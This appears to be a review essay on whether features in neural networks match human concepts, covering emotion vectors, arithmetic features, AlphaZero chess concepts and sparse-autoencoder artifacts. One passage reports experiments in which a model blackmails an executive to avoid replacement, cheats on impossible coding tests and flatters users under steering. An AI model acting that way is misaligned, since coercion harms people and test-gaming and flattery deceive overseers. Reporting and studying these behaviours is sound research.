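They began with 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the residual stream during each story, starting at the 50th token so that the emotion had time to become clear, and calculated

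emotion vector = average activation for this emotion − average activation over all the emotions

They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. Each resulting vector is a direction in the model's activations, so it is a candidate feature, but it did not come from a sparse autoencoder.

The vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one test, a user wrote that they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and felt great. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The rest of the message was the same, so the increase must depend on what the number implied.

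The arrangement of the emotion vectors resembles the standard psychological arrangement of emotions. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, the direction along which the vectors differed most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the next direction correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. CLIP's emotion map had much the same two axes. Sofroniew and colleagues say they were not surprised to find these axes, because even simple word embeddings might produce them.

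The researchers started with 171 human words for emotions, so they were bound to get 171 vectors with human labels. The individual features therefore can't show that Claude would have divided emotions this way if the researchers had looked for features without choosing the labels first.

In one respect, the emotion features differ from ordinary human concepts. Using dialogues, the researchers made separate vectors for the emotions of whoever was speaking and those of the other person. The two vectors for the same emotion were almost at right angles, yet the vectors within each set were arranged relative to one another in nearly the same way. People use the word "angry" for both speakers, but a detector based on one of these vectors would largely miss the other person's anger. The two sets also show that different features within one model can have matching geometry.

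The vectors also represent the emotion relevant to the current text, not a character's lasting mood. A person can stay angry while talking about something else. The researchers trained a classifier to detect lasting emotional states, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little discernible emotional content.

Steering provides better evidence that the model uses the vectors. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and calculated a preference score for each one. These scores ranged from around 580 to nearly 2,500 before steering. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

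The researchers also tested an earlier version of the model in a fictional company, where it discovered that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. In programming tasks whose tests were impossible to pass honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and 70% of the time when it was strongly added. Adding the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made the model more likely to agree with users inappropriately.

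Most of these effects are what someone would predict from the labels, which is evidence for the matching claim because the researchers had not used blackmail or cheating to define the vectors. Other effects would have been harder to predict. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. A large amount of "angry" did too, because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. Adding "desperate" could increase cheating without any sign of desperation in the model's writing. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that Claude feels emotions, and that the mechanisms may be quite different from those in people.

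### Whose concepts?

All these comparisons need a human standard, but people don't share a single one. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B with people on the odd-one-out task. People disagreed often enough that no method could predict more than about 68% of their choices, and Llama's representations predicted fewer than that. Goh and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared the Trump neuron's response to other politicians with their own sense of who is close to him, since his supporters and opponents might rank those people differently.

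Languages also group things differently. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, while English has one word for both. A feature that matched the English "blue" exactly would therefore be too broad for either Russian word. Because of this difference in vocabulary, Marjieh and colleagues collected colour names in both languages from both people and GPT models.

Most of the studies use English as the standard and don't test other languages. Sofroniew and colleagues' list leaves out any emotion that English has no single word for. Oneata and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other languages or to objects from outside the West. Typicality presumably varies by place too, since the bird people think of first depends partly on which birds live nearby. A low score on Shani and colleagues' test could therefore mean either that a model doesn't capture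 typicality or that it learned typicality from a wider range of people than those who gave the ratings in the 1970s.

This is a particular problem for language-independent features. If a model uses the same feature for "blue" in English and for both Russian words, the feature can't match the concepts of both languages, and the model would need further features to separate the two Russian blues. Shani and colleagues quote the linguist William Croft, who holds that categories vary between languages but that speakers map them onto a common conceptual space. Shared features might then correspond to regions of that space, and each language's words to different combinations of them. Researchers could test this by showing a model a series of blues from light to dark, asking for their names in English and in Russian, and checking which features change where Russian speakers switch words.

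## Are there abstract features that match no human concept?

Most comparisons between models and people start from human words or judgments, which makes it hard to discover a feature that matches neither. A feature can respond to the same thing in very different forms even if people have no name for it and never group its examples together. At least some such features exist, and while a few are easy to describe, others take experts hours to learn.

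### Six plus nine

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, as well as how it finds opposites. Haiku adds the numbers along two paths at once. On one path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

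The researchers then looked at ordinary text that activated the 6-and-9 feature, and much of it contained no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where Haiku had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so it should end at about 6 + 39 = 45. The feature was also often active in academic citations, such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation combined features from the plain sums with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0.

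When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if Haiku was adding 9 and 9. The feature comes from the transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained, but the swap is good evidence that Haiku itself uses the feature to work out the year.

The label "adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9" is short and accurate, and anyone who has memorised an addition table knows that 6 + 9 = 15. But people don't have a concept that covers both the end of an astronomical observation and the publication date of volume 36. The feature therefore supports the labelling and use claims, but there is no human concept to compare it with for the matching claim.

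When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which gives no hint of the feature. But the graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the plain sum. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

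### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

People already understand addition, so they can recognise what the 6-and-9 feature does. A feature for something that even experts don't know would be harder to recognise. One place to look for one is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations, so a network can evidently arrive at human concepts without learning from people.

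Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with positions in which two versions of the program, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had rejected, and looked for a direction v, with most entries zero, such that

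v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the continuation AlphaZero preferred, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a rejected one. Such a direction represents something more present in the preferred continuation. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and some that applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished program less than 20% of the time. They trained it on example positions for each candidate concept and tested whether it improved on other positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

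They then tested for novelty by reconstructing each direction twice, once from AlphaZero's activations on its own games and once from its activations on human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages. The novelty test is indirect because it measures what AlphaZero represents when it processes human games, not what the players know. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely use in games could pass as new.

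Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
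|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One puzzle shows how an ordinary-looking move can involve an unfamiliar concept. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, which develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first put it on g5, and retreated to e3 only after a black pawn attacked it by advancing to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

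Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and studying AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. When the researchers trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by also training it on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved it much less. The grandmaster experiment had no such control, so we can be less confident that the particular concepts caused the grandmasters' gains.

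The result counts against the labelling claim, though it may support other versions of the hope that features track human concepts. The researchers found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Their description of the concept behind the bishop move mentions exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, which would fit many good chess moves.

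The result is more encouraging for the broader claim in *Zoom In* that people can study and understand features. If the gains are real, a feature that matches no existing concept can become a human concept. But people could learn to play like AlphaZero without being able to explain its plan, and even after studying, these players chose its move less than half the time. Someone checking a model feature by feature also couldn't rely on world champions to study each one. The filters selected concepts that another network could learn, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

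### Do better models have clearer or stranger features?

Chris Olah, who led the work on *Zoom In*, had already conjectured that both would happen in turn. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate. In this account, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah expected this to continue until models reached roughly human performance, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

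Olah's evidence was his experience that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. He speculated that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could understand them with effort. The chess study provides some support for both guesses.

In a later review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan objected that a model could have humanlike concepts that researchers still couldn't recover. People's concepts are easy for other people to understand, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the brain's wiring. Filan also knew of nobody who had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a Go program. The chess study has since come closer to that kind of discovery.

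Experiments on vision models give little support to the rising part of Olah's curve. Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks by asking online workers to predict which pictures activate a neuron. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had learned from about a million pictures and others from 400 million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the two newest designs were harder. Networks that classified pictures more accurately, or made decisions more like people's, were no easier to interpret either. But the study tested single neurons, so a larger network might have had clear features spread over several neurons.

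Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with that test. They replaced the pictures that strongly excite a unit with pictures that excite it only moderately and so reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. They could apparently rule out the wrong picture by inferring what the unit doesn't respond to. Correcting for these different baselines reversed the order of the two networks.

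Their own tests used dictionary features, and participants could not find the answer by eliminating a wrong one. Participants saw what activates a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to activate in a new picture or described it in their own words. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were, and confidence is on a five-point scale.

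| Model | Training | Location | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | pictures only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | pictures only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did best on both tests, although the other models are newer and built for a wider range of uses. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were. Features were easier to understand in models where they respond to small, definite parts of a picture, and in models whose broad categories resemble people's.

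The comparison may favour ViT-B because it learned from categories that people chose, and because Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for sorting pictures into ImageNet categories. The other models may have clearer features for subjects outside those categories. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that better models have clearer concepts.

The trend can be different when researchers design a model to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models whose representations have to be understandable to people. All four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved as training compute increased about a thousandfold. This result doesn't test the conjecture, because the design discourages alien concepts from the start.

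### Features that depend on the dictionary

An odd feature in a dictionary may come from the method rather than from an odd concept in the model. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) explains two ways this can happen, both caused by the penalty on activity, which favours fewer active features.

In the first example, a small dictionary has features for circle, square, red, blue and green. A text about a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can instead have six features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one has to be active. Suppose the "blue" and "square" features have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and each is active at a strength of 1. The penalty is then proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature, also of length 1, can produce the same reconstruction at a strength of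 √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

The second problem is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both should be active whenever "Lily" appears, but training rewards the dictionary for using fewer active features, so only the "Lily" feature activates. The broader feature then comes to represent women's names except "Lily". Its strongest examples would still suggest the label "women's names", and only a test of sensitivity would show that it misses "Lily". The broader feature now matches no human concept, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has a concept of women's names other than "Lily".

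Researchers have tended to build larger dictionaries as they have used more compute. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of features for Claude 3 Sonnet increased with compute, somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. The larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, but they also make it harder to decide which level of detail is the model's own.

Narrower features are also harder to label. *FADE* (2025), which tests how well descriptions fit features, found lower scores for larger dictionaries. Text that matches a slightly inaccurate description may still activate a feature in a small dictionary, but not the narrower feature that replaces it in a large dictionary. A low score can therefore result from a bad label even when the feature itself is good.

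Dhimoïla and colleagues pointed out that, for vision-language models, many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. Two training runs on the same model that start from different random numbers could therefore produce different features. A strange feature is more likely to belong to the model if it reappears in several dictionaries and if changing it has the effect expected from its label, as changing the 6-and-9 feature did.

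One proposed remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, divides the dictionary into groups and requires the earlier groups to rebuild the activations without help from the later ones. This pushes the earlier groups towards broader features and reduces both problems. But when Grindrod sampled such a dictionary, the group that should have been the most general still included a feature whose label was about error handling in one method of running computer code.

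### Labels made of familiar words

Splitting and absorption can make a model seem stranger than it is, but labels can make it seem more human than it is, because people and language models write them in words people already use. If none of those words fits a feature, the label will name the closest familiar idea.

Automatic labels can replace an unusual category with a familiar one. Grindrod gives an example from the one-layer model that Anthropic studied before Claude 3 Sonnet. A language model labelled one feature as words for physical actions that involve force or effort, but the feature's strongest examples were phrases such as "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", which involve very little effort. The feature seems to respond to verbs that take a part of the body as their subject or object. A human-written label, which mentioned verbs related to the human body, was closer.

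A labeller's confidence doesn't reveal such mistakes. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but agreed with each other least about them. Researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, perhaps partly because its features seem clear.

The choice of method can favour familiar features too. Templeton and colleagues had no definitive measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss, partly because they had found that a low loss tended to go with interpretable features. That is sensible for a tool meant to help people understand a model, but if researchers prefer methods that produce interpretable features, finding such features is weaker evidence that the model itself is organised that way.

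### Parts of meaning or a web of relations?

Grindrod mainly asks whether dictionary features are the basic parts from which a language model builds the meanings of words. If they are, the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader, each to some degree. Grindrod instead defends holism, the view that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. Older word embeddings suggest holism, since the meaning of "king" in them depends on which words are close to it, not on the particular numbers in its vector.

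Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that features can add up to a model's activations without being parts of meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, some strips would be identical, so strips from several words could be combined to rebuild another. The shared strips would reflect how the words were printed rather than what they mean.

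People can interpret many features, which makes them better candidates than strips of paper, so Grindrod also looks at what the features represent. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the one-layer model had only four noticeably active features. The strongest was for forms of the word "grow", which leaves little of the meaning for the other three to supply. A random sample from a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B included features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and sports injuries, which are too specific to be the basic ingredients of other meanings.

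The philosopher Jerry Fodor also raised an older objection. If "red" consists of "colour" and something else, we should be able to remove "colour" and keep the rest. But whatever remains would have to pick out red without picking out a colour, which seems impossible. Grindrod adds that features make this harder because their strength can vary, and it is unclear what it would mean for "king" to be half as royal.

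Grindrod concludes that features are units of meaning on a par with words, and that both belong to one network of similarities. This conclusion requires features to be countable, although directions in space vary continuously. Sonnet's features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall lie close together, and Grindrod has to assume that the directions between them don't represent further meanings.

The best reply comes from experiments that change features, such as the swap that made Haiku give the opposite of "hot" instead of the opposite of "small". Swapping strips of paper can't change meaning in such a predictable way. The reply is incomplete, however, because the experiment separated the parts of a task but didn't separate the parts of the meaning of "small".

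The circuits program also doesn't require features to have basic meanings. Olah and colleagues needed features that people can understand and connections that people can read, and a feature for salt could serve as well as one for "royal". Holism would still make the work harder, because a list of separate labels leaves out the relations between features. For example, "Lily" has its own feature, so someone who finds the "women's names" feature inactive can't conclude from that alone that the text contains no woman's name.
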